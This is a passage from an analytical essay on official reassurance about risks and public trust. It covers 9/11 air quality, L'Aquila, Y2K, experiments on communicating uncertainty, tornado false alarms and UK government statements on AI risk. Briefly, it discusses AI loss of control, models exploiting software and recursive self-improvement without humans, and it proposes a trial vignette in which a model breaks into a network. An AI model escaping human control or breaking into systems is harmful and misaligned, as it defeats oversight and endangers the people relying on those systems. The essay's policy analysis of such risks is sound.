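| Dissatisfied with | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Believability of information on outdoor air | 61% |
| Believability of information on indoor air | 63% |
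| Information on health risks, all respondents | 64% |
| The same, people who had worked near the site | 72% |
| The same, residents of Lower Manhattan | 71% |

Only 11.8 percent of the questionnaires came back, so the EPA Office of Inspector General declined to draw conclusions about the whole city. Over half of the respondents had a university degree, compared with about a quarter of New Yorkers, and angry people may have been more likely to reply. Respondents were also recalling events from about 18 months earlier.

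The survey's last replies arrived on July 31, 2003, three weeks before the inspector general reported on the missing data and the White House edits. Her findings therefore can't have caused the disbelief, though earlier press criticism might have. Most respondents said that in the weeks after the attack they had thought the air in Lower Manhattan could harm them. If they remembered correctly, they had never accepted the reassurance. The Union of Concerned Scientists says rescue workers did believe it. Both accounts may be right, since a worker could trust the agency in September 2001 and be bitter about it in 2003.

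Disbelief did not lead many people to protect themselves. Most respondents knew that a contaminated home needed professional cleaning, but few of those in Manhattan and Brooklyn who reported contamination had paid for cleaning. As with home shelters, the cost may have deterred them.

### L'Aquila, 2009

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, was predicting a larger one, and late that month an alarm about the nearby town of Sulmona proved false. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called the Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientific advisers, to a meeting in L'Aquila on March 31. According to Eos, a wiretap later implicated him in the attempt to reassure the public. Physics World reports that the trial judge called the meeting part of a "media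 operation".

Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave the reassurance in a television interview, saying the scientific community had told him the situation was good "because of the continuous discharge of energy". Oskin notes in *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* that he said this before the commission had met.

His theory was that small shocks use up the energy that a large one would need. Each step of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, or $10^{1.5}$. To match one earthquake of magnitude 6.3, shocks of magnitude 3.3 would have to number

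$$10^{1.5 \times (6.3 - 3.3)} = 10^{4.5} \approx 32{,}000$$

L'Aquila had felt a few hundred tremors, most of them weaker than that. A seismologist could have quickly refuted the theory, but De Bernardinis had presented it as the view of seismologists, so residents had little reason to seek a second opinion.

At 3:32 a.m. on April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed more than 300 people. Two smaller shocks had come a few hours earlier. Relatives of the dead testified that their families used to go outdoors after a tremor but stayed in this time because officials had told them there was no danger.

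### Who had reassured L'Aquila?

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. As ScienceAlert explains, the judge convicted them for a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk. He said explicitly that he was not punishing them for failing to predict an earthquake, although newspapers often reported that he was.

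The scientists replied that they had reassured nobody. Giulio Selvaggi, a seismologist, said in Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in purple, the color for the highest hazard. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* reports that a lawyer for Enzo Boschi, who had headed the national geophysics institute, challenged anyone to find a word in the minutes that was not "exactly the opposite of a reassurance".

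The lawyer was overstating his case. According to the minutes, Boschi said that a large earthquake soon was unlikely, though nobody could rule it out. That was mildly reassuring, and it was a fair estimate. Earthquakes had devastated L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703. If one comes about every 300 years, the chance in an ordinary week is about 1 in 15,600. If the tremors had made it a hundred times more likely, the chance would still have been only about 1 in 156. A resident of an old stone house could reasonably decide to sleep in the car even though the scientists were correct to call a disaster improbable.

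A better criticism is that the commission did not publicly correct De Bernardinis. He had gone on television and attributed a false theory to scientists, who were the people best placed to correct it. Their lawyers argued that talking to the public was the job of civil protection officials. That may be a good legal defense, but without a correction, residents were left with a claim that carried the scientists' authority and omitted their caution. The minutes, which show what the scientists said, came out only after the earthquake.

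In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six experts but upheld the conviction of the official, De Bernardinis, over 13 deaths. It acquitted him over 16 others and cut his sentence to two years. A year later Italy's highest court upheld both the experts' acquittals and the ruling on De Bernardinis, as INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* and Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) report.

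The appeals court thus accepted that one man's reassurance had contributed to 13 specific deaths, even though the scientists' lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter*. Of the three cases, this one has the most direct evidence that a false reassurance changed what people did. But that evidence comes from bereaved relatives looking back, and those who died could not confirm why they had stayed indoors.

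The trial may have changed officials' behavior more than the public's. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had warned of a "chilling effect" on experts, and the head of the Major Risks Commission resigned after the 2012 verdict. About three months later, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany passed on a warning of a possible strong shock, and thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors, but no strong shock came. One false alarm doesn't prove that the convictions made officials quicker to issue warnings, but officials who may go to prison for reassuring people, but not for alarming them, have an obvious reason to do so.

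### The year-2000 computer problem

Some reassurances prove correct, but they usually get much less attention. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

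By 1999 organizations had repaired and tested a great deal of software, and official statements became calmer. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says that the committee's members were growing more comfortable about the United States but had "far less confidence" in other countries. In a November 4 statement summarized by the State Department's International Information Programs, Koskinen, who led the federal response, said that the country's power grids, telecommunications, financial networks and key transportation systems would make the change successfully. He also said that no amount of testing could ensure perfection. He expected problems in sectors where many organizations had started late, and urged everyone to have contingency plans.

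Koskinen's statement does much better on the four questions than "their air is safe to breathe". He named the systems he was confident about and the kind of organization he was worried about, and he had test results to support him. The statement was weakest on outside checking. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained that industries were withholding survey results, mostly for fear of lawsuits and of losing business to competitors. Congress responded with a law that gave some legal protection to good-faith statements about readiness, which made it less risky for companies to be candid.

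The reassurance about Y2K held up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000), Koskinen reported no major problems over the first weekend of January but warned that small businesses might have trouble when they reopened. According to Baptist Press, he said on January 1 that it was too soon to be certain, and declared victory only on January 3, after watching the banks operate for a day. Some systems did fail, including one that processed images from American spy satellites, which broke down at the date change and took days to recover fully.

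Koskinen may have succeeded because he had an easier danger to talk about than the other officials did, and not because he was candid. Everyone knew when it would arrive, and engineers could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, while British officials in 1990 had no such test for beef.

The good outcome also made the earlier warnings look foolish. Countries that had spent far less on repairs had few serious failures, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, carried the heading "Crisis Averted", but the public can't easily tell a crisis averted by repairs from a false alarm.

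### The trouble with studying only failures

Governments seldom set up an inquiry into a reassurance that came true. Suppose officials issue 1,000 reassurances. In 900 of them the evidence supports the claim, and 1 percent of these fail anyway. In the other 100 officials overclaim, and 10 percent fail. If every failure leads to an inquiry, there will be 9 inquiries into well-founded statements and 10 into overclaims. Someone who reads all the inquiries will conclude that officials overclaim about half the time:

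$$\frac{10}{9 + 10} \approx 53\%$$

The true figure is 10 percent. The same reader will also miss 90 of the 100 overclaims, because by luck they did not fail. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real bias. The cases of beef, New York's air and L'Aquila show how official reassurance can fail, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does. The year-2000 case doesn't correct this bias, because it is a single success chosen for contrast rather than at random. A fair estimate would have to start with a list of reassurances drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

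### What an inquiry can find out

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what, and when. The Phillips inquiry cost £27 million and filled 16 volumes, but Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who reviewed it for the London Review of Books, found its thoroughness more remarkable than its cost or length. The inquiry also published witness statements and transcripts, so readers can check its conclusions. Because of such work, we know that a British official doubted in 1988 what his minister declared in 1990, and that a draft contained a warning about asbestos that was later removed. Historians of civil defense waited decades for comparable documents about Eisenhower.

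Inquiries are less dependable when they assign blame. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports a widespread view that Phillips was lenient with scientists while criticizing nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers. In L'Aquila, the first court and the appeals court heard much the same account but reached different verdicts on six of the seven defendants.

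No inquiry can observe what would have happened if officials had been candid. If Gummer had called the risk from beef remote but real, sales might have slumped in 1990, and people might have felt less betrayed in 1996. Phillips's view that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake depends on a well-informed guess about this. In New York, most survey respondents said they had thought the air was dangerous anyway, so a franker EPA might have increased their use of masks more than it changed their beliefs.

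The effect of candor is hardest to guess in the case of L'Aquila. If residents had heard that the danger had risen a hundredfold, to less than 1 percent a week, they might have slept in their cars on April 5. Or they might have done so for the first few nights and then gone back to bed, since the tremors had already lasted for months. To find out how people respond to candor, researchers have to give different messages to similar groups, as some did with messages about COVID-19.

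## Experiments and field studies on candor, error and later belief

Officials often leave uncertainty out of their statements because they think admitting it would make the public trust them less. Researchers, many of them at the University of Cambridge, have tested this fear in large experiments, and it looks exaggerated, at least when the official can express the uncertainty as a number.

### What it costs to admit uncertainty

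Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had written the report.

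Researchers usually report the size of such differences as $d$, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the groups don't differ and you pick one person at random from each, either person is equally likely to give the higher answer. If $d$ is 0.2, the person from the higher-scoring group will give the higher answer about 56 percent of the time, and if $d$ is 0.5, about 64 percent of the time.

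Pooling the four experiments gave these effects, compared with stating the number alone:

| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range understood that the number was uncertain, but they trusted it almost as much and its source no less. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in both more than the range did. In one experiment the range was very wide (unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000), yet trust in the civil servants responsible did not drop significantly. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust either, because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. An official who adds "estimated" to a shaky claim can point to the word if the claim proves wrong, but has told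 the public almost nothing about how uncertain the claim is.

The Cambridge team also tested this with a real news article. On October 15, 2019, the BBC News website randomly showed readers one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Readers who saw the rate with a range (3.9 percent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%") thought it a little less certain than readers who saw only 3.9 percent, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

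Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results for a frightening topic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In the first months of the pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding a vague sentence about uncertainty instead lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12 points. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range did not significantly lower trust even when the number was a forecast of deaths in the coming week.

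Candor about uncertainty didn't raise trust in either experiment. Admitting doubt seems to have little immediate effect, good or bad, on trust in an official.

Some of the evidence is less encouraging. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study of environmental health risks by Johnson and Slovic, in which about a third of participants felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40 percent did not think the government was telling the truth. Another team found that people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range had less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number did.

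The Cambridge results are also hard to apply to official reassurance. An unemployment figure comes with a range because statisticians can calculate the likely error from their sample. British officials had no such range for the risk from beef in 1990, and an AI developer has none for the chance that a new model will do something its testers didn't think to test for. Often the most they can honestly say is that they don't know, or that the evidence is weak, and these admissions reduce trust the most. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* describes two randomized trials in which people read that the evidence on eye protection against COVID-19 was of either low or high quality. Those who read that it was low trusted the information less and were less inclined to wear eye protection. They were right to respond this way, but their response may be unwelcome to an official who wants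 people to wear it.

Officials can also claim too much doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped telling the public that vaccines don't cause autism and began saying that a link could not be ruled out. In an experiment described by the University of Copenhagen (2026), nearly 3,000 Americans read the old wording, the new wording or neither. Those who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. The research on vaccines and autism is fairly clear, so the new wording was no more candid than the old.

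### Openness about drawbacks

Admitting a flaw in your product or policy is harder than admitting that a number is imprecise. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of candor on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Some participants read vague descriptions of a vaccine, and others read open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities.

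Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Officials who chose it would have given up later trust without getting more people to act now. In this experiment, they could have increased acceptance only if they had a better vaccine to describe.

The trade-off is clearer in an experiment on nuclear power. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, took arguments for a new power station from British government documents and rewrote them to include drawbacks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. They gave each of 1,034 adults one of the two versions. People who read the balanced version rated it as more trustworthy ($d = 0.17$) and thought better of whoever had produced it ($d = 0.20$), but people who read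 the original were more supportive of the power station. The researchers didn't measure support beforehand, so we can't tell whether the original raised it, the balanced version lowered it, or both.

In a companion experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, Kerr and colleagues compared a National Health Service page, which called the vaccines "safe and effective", with a balanced text nearly twice as long. Among the 1,959 people who read one of these, neither average trust nor willingness to be vaccinated differed significantly between the two texts. But trust varied with prior attitudes, as it had for nuclear power. People who already liked vaccines trusted both texts, while skeptics trusted the balanced one more. Only the most enthusiastic 14 percent or so found the one-sided text more trustworthy.

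One-sided reassurance therefore seems to work best on people who hardly need it. This is a problem for officials, who are usually trying to reach skeptics.

Whether the benefits of candor outweigh its drawbacks depends on how soon the speaker will need to be believed again. A health official during an epidemic might reasonably worry more about this month's vaccinations than about trust in the next epidemic. A frontier AI developer releases a new model every few months and makes new safety claims each time, so it has more reason to protect its credibility. The same is true of a government agency that expects to exist for decades, but not of a minister who expects to have moved to another job before trust is needed again.

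### When a confident claim proves wrong

In all these experiments, people judged the message without finding out whether it was correct. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial in which people did find out, which makes the trial the closest match to the history of official reassurance.

In November 2020, before most people had heard how well any COVID-19 vaccine worked, researchers asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government health representative announcing a vaccine on the news. Half read a confident version, in which the representative began, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective," and promised that it would significantly reduce infections and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other half read that the vaccine was between 50 and 70 percent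 effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things "we don't know yet". The representative then said that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections and that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions.

Everyone then imagined looking up the research a week later and finding that the most reliable study put the figure nearer to 40 percent. Batteux and colleagues measured trust and vaccination plans both before and after this news:

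| | Advantage of the uncertain announcement at first ($d$) | After the bad news ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | none | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the representative | none | 0.38 |
| Belief that the vaccine works | none | 0.22 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | none | 0.20 |

The first column shows that the confident announcement did not increase trust or willingness to be vaccinated, although Batteux and colleagues had predicted that people would at first prefer it. By late 2020 people may have expected uncertainty about COVID-19 and seen nothing odd in a cautious official.

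The second column supports the main prediction, that an official who sounded certain would lose more trust when the claim failed. People mostly held the failure against the speaker, and the result for vaccination is weaker than the one for trust. Plans to get vaccinated fell significantly further in the group that had heard the confident announcement, but the final gap of 0.20 between the groups could fairly easily be chance.

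Trust fell a great deal in both groups, though candor made the fall smaller. On a standard measure of how much of the variation in answers each factor explains, the bad news scored 0.37 and the difference between the announcements scored 0.03. An official who included a few caveats would still lose trust after a failure.

This trial has other limitations. The confident official was wrong by 20 percentage points and the uncertain one by only 10, measured from the bottom of the range, so some of the extra trust in the uncertain official may have come from the smaller error rather than the candor. The uncertain announcement also combined a range, an explanation and softer promises, and we don't know which of these made the difference. Finally, participants only read that a week had passed between the announcement and the bad news. Over a real week, many people would have forgotten what the official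 said.

The participants were mostly young, female and well educated. They started out with little trust in the government's handling of COVID-19 (an average of 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5), so the government may have had less trust to lose than a popular one would.

Three earlier studies that Batteux and colleagues summarize had mixed results. When participants learned that a terrorist attack had taken place, they blamed intelligence forecasters less if the forecasters had admitted uncertainty. Investors lost trust in financial forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and turned out to be wrong, but they didn't withdraw their money. With geological forecasts, whether the forecaster had sounded certain made no detectable difference.

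Unlike the shelter skeptics of 1961, who rejected the message but went on trusting Kennedy, the investors blamed the messenger and kept the investment. It would be useful to know when people react in each way, because only the investors' reaction could weaken the messenger's next warning.

Batteux and colleagues asked people whether they still trusted the representative, but didn't test how they would respond if he announced a new danger. As the worked example about warnings showed, we can't infer that response from lower trust alone.

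*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers some evidence that distrust can spread more widely. It describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent of them said that communication from scientists and politicians about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of this group felt that important information had been missing, including about harms and uncertainties. But people who already dislike vaccines have a motive to blame the officials who promote them, and the survey had no comparison group. As in the British vaccine dispute after BSE, people came to doubt another reassurance rather than a warning.

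### Does bad news really weigh more?

Slovic based his asymmetry principle partly on a rating exercise. He asked 103 college students how much each of 45 imaginary news events about a large nuclear power plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad events, such as an accident or a cover-up, affected trust far more than good ones, such as a year without safety problems. The event that raised trust most was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. The students seem to have cared more about whether outsiders could stop the managers than about the managers' good record.

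A weakness of the exercise is that the students predicted how their trust would change, and nobody measured whether it did. Batteux and colleagues measured trust before and after a failure, but they had no group in which the claim proved correct, so they couldn't compare the loss with a gain.

Poortinga and Pidgeon tested another explanation of the asymmetry, people's prior attitudes. If most people in a survey dislike an industry, they will readily believe a scandal and distrust a clean inspection, so on average bad news will seem to count for more even if it has no special power. Genetically modified food in Britain was a good test case because it had both supporters and opponents. In a survey of 396 people, bad events again affected trust more than good ones. Prior attitudes explained some of this, since the difference was smaller among supporters of the technology than among opponents.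 Similarly, in the two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust*, people's later trust in the industry depended on both the type of news and their initial trust.

If this is right, the same failure will damage some speakers' credibility much more than others'. A well-liked agency might keep the public's trust after one wrong reassurance, while a distrusted company could be right for years and gain little trust. A failure could also divide the public, if people who were already suspicious take it as proof that they were right and others see it as bad luck.

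### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

The best evidence on how an official mistake affects people's response to the next warning comes from the weather. The US National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings, and about three in four are false alarms. This sounds worse than it is. The United States has about 1,200 tornadoes a year and about 3,100 counties, so the average chance of a tornado in a particular county on a particular day is roughly

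$$\frac{1{,}200}{3{,}100 \times 365} \approx \frac{1}{940}$$

If a warning means the event has about a 1 in 4 chance of happening, the danger is more than two hundred times higher than usual. Ignoring warnings because most are wrong is therefore a bad mistake.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found signs that people do make this mistake. They compared the casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent warnings in the same area that had been false alarms, allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. Where the false-alarm share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. They also estimated that the Weather Service couldn't save lives by simply issuing more warnings, because the extra false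 alarms would do about as much harm as catching more tornadoes would prevent. This is a problem for Sandman's advice to err on the alarming side, at least where the same people hear the warnings repeatedly.

Simmons and Sutter inferred from deaths and injuries that people had stopped taking shelter. Later researchers asked people directly and got conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter. Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would shelter.

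Both teams found that people have little idea how often warnings in their county are wrong. In the southeastern surveys, residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. This makes a simple "cry wolf" effect harder to believe but doesn't rule it out, since people can tire of sirens without counting the false alarms. People also disagree with forecasters about what a false alarm is. If a tornado hits a barn ten miles away, the forecaster counts the warning as correct, but a family that sheltered in the bathtub for half an hour may feel that nothing happened, or that they narrowly escaped.

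A laboratory experiment can remove some of this confusion. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if untreated roads froze. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt was a false alarm. Large differences in the false-alarm rate affected how well participants decided, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more, as they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This fits the Cambridge results, in which people also coped well with uncertainty when it came with a number.

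A tornado that arrives without a warning is tornado forecasting's closest equivalent to a false reassurance. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger and colleagues (2015) asked residents of tornado-prone areas about these missed tornadoes and about false alarms. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning.

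This is a case of past errors affecting later belief, and the effect appears to include errors on the side of calm. But the Weather Service has nothing to gain from playing down tornadoes, so when it misses one, people will probably think it careless rather than biased toward calm. An agency that promotes beef or a company that sells AI models has an obvious motive for sounding calm, so its failures to warn may do less harm to the credibility of its later warnings. Also, failing to warn of a tornado is different from assuring people that none is coming.

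### Experiments on messages about AI risk

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about nearer problems such as bias and misinformation. Warnings about AI can therefore change what people think, at least in the short run.

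*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether reading about AI described as if it were a person changes how people answer questions about it, including questions about losing control of AI and whether safety testing works. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared the usual one-line chatbot disclaimer with fuller explanations of what can go wrong when people ask about their health. The researchers predicted that the fuller explanations would lower trust in the chatbot but leave people more confident in deciding whether to rely on it. This experiment is relevant to candor, but it concerns trust in the product, and people could learn to distrust a chatbot's medical advice while thinking better of the company that warned them.

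No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to a new warning about AI after an earlier reassurance turns out to be wrong. So the central worry about AI messaging rests on analogy with vaccines, tornadoes and nuclear power.

### A trial that would test the worry

Such a trial would not be hard to run. It could extend the design that Batteux and colleagues used:

1. Participants read about a new AI model. Some read a confident claim from the developer that the model cannot break into computer systems. Others read a candid version, that the developer's tests found no such ability but may have missed something. A third group reads only that the model is available.
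2. A week later, half of each group reads that the model broke into a company's network. The other half reads that it has caused no trouble.
3. The developer then makes a statement about a different danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. Half of the participants read a warning and half read a reassurance. Everyone says how likely the danger is, before and after reading the statement.

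The experiment needs a group that hears no safety claim at the start. A break-in by an AI model is frightening, so people who have just read about one may be more likely to believe the next warning, even if they have little trust in the company. Comparing them with people who read about a quiet week could hide any loss of credibility. The fair comparison is between people who all read about the break-in but had heard different things from the developer beforehand.

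If people who heard the confident claim believed the later warning less than people who heard no claim, they would be treating the developer as careless, which would directly support the worry about AI. If they discounted only a later reassurance, they would be treating the developer as biased toward understating risk, and the danger would be smaller than usually assumed.

The second result is hard to establish because it requires showing that an effect on warnings is absent or tiny. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size $d$ between two groups, a trial needs about $15.7/d^2$ people in each, or about 390 for $d = 0.2$. The design has 12 groups (three opening statements, two outcomes and two final messages), so it would need about 4,700 people to finish. That is fewer than half as many as took part in the 12-country study of COVID-19 statistics.

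Participants should also be able to act on the final warning. Many Chicagoans who took the sirens seriously in 1959 thought that nothing they did would help, and a question about belief alone would miss this. The warning could concern a danger with a simple remedy, such as a five-minute change to a security setting, so that the researchers could count how many people made the change.

An imaginary developer would keep opinions of a real company from skewing the comparison, but it would have no reputation, and reputation seems to matter a good deal. The researchers should ask beforehand how much people trust AI companies, then check whether the failure does more damage among those who were already suspicious. With about a thousand more participants, they could add a version in which a government agency gives the last warning, to see whether one company's mistake makes people doubt everyone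 who talks about AI.

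## What governments have said about AI risk

Governments have been changing their public statements about AI. In October 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that people need not lose sleep over humanity losing control of AI. In November 2026, one of his successors told members of Parliament that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". In September 2026, President Trump had called warnings of this sort a "hoax".

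### Denial, assurance and admission

An official who talks about a danger can take one of three positions:

| Position | What the official claims | What would discredit it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The danger isn't real, or isn't worth acting on | Good evidence of the danger, even if nobody has been hurt |
| Assurance | The danger is real, and someone has it under control | Harm, or the discovery that the safeguards are weak |
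| Admission | The danger is real, and nobody has it under control yet | Years in which nothing happens |

Officials can reassure the public by denying a danger or by saying that the country is ready for it, but a denial is easier to discredit. If an AI system broke into a bank and staff stopped it before anyone lost money, an official who had denied the danger would look foolish, while one who had said that banks were ready would look right.

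The shelter slogans of 1961 were assurances, whereas Eisenhower admitted the danger only in his diary. Publicly admitting a danger can't be false reassurance, but it can turn out to be a false alarm, and it doesn't reduce the danger.

### Sunak's advice about sleep

Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society on October 26, 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quotes it at length. Sunak said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could exploit it. He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", but that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He added that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be incredibly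 serious if it did.

"This" most naturally refers to losing control, the risk he had just described. But Computer Weekly began its report by saying that AI risks in general were nothing to lose sleep over. Later accounts similarly repeated *Life* magazine's 1961 shelter estimate without its main condition.

Sunak does fairly well on the four questions. He made a limited claim and attached conditions to it ("right now", "uncertain and unlikely"). The day before, his government had published its own analysis of the risks, including loss of control, so outsiders could see what he was relying on. He is weakest on what he knew. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it, so no independent test supported his judgment that the risk was "unlikely". He also argued that Britain shouldn't rush to write laws for something it didn't yet fully understand, but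 if officials understood AI too poorly to regulate it, they couldn't be sure that people could sleep soundly.

In his defense, telling people not to lose sleep over superintelligent AI would have been reasonable even if the risk had been large, because an ordinary citizen in 2023 could do nothing about it by lying awake.

Many critics at the time thought he was too worried. At a Royal Society event the day before the speech, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, an AI company, complained about the attention going to "a small basket of speculative risks". The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, took the speech as a warning that humanity could lose control of AI, and cautioned against regulating too much in its response, *AI overregulation risks human progress*. People came to see the speech as reassuring mainly later, once the line about sleep was quoted without the sentences around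 it.

### Asking for confidence in September 2026

Sunak also announced a government institute to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute. Over the next three years, ministers' warnings became more specific. In a 2025 letter about the institute, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks. In April 2026, two ministers warned company leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, which had previously taken rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

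In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, also acknowledged "risks to national security" that month when members of Parliament questioned him, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

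Two of his ministers described the risk differently. Louise Haigh, effectively his deputy, told a trade union congress that there were "huge risks" without the right guardrails. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that the country should be neither complacent nor "hyperbolic", and that people should have confidence in Britain's safeguards. LBC's *Haigh warns of 'huge risk' from AI* reported both remarks.

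Reynolds's assurance does worse than Sunak's speech. In LBC's account he didn't identify the safeguards, so a listener had nothing to check. The best known of them was the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it can't legally compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. They think highly of its work and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But an assurance based on such a safeguard should mention that it depends on the consent of the companies being checked.

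The government also had not decided which safeguards it needed. On September 23 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that ministers were still examining how existing institutions and rules should respond, and were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That position is sensible, but it is an odd basis for asking the public to be confident.

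Reynolds may have meant only that Britain had better arrangements than most countries, which was probably true. Because the remark was so vague, it is hard to accuse him of false reassurance, but the public also learned very little from it.

### The letter of November 29

Two months later the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote the prime minister a four-page letter, which he asked them to publish. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they said that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The end point they had in mind was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable one, which designs the next, with no human involved.

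They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This acknowledges that nobody has shown the techniques will work on such systems, though it doesn't mean they will fail.

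Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, summarized the evidence behind the letter. The institute drew on three years of its own research and on figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups:

- In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on fewer than 1 percent of the company's research tasks. By August the share was 26 percent.
- At the start of the year the average OpenAI researcher managed AI agents doing about half a working day's labor each day. That had grown to nearly six eight-hour days.
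- Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

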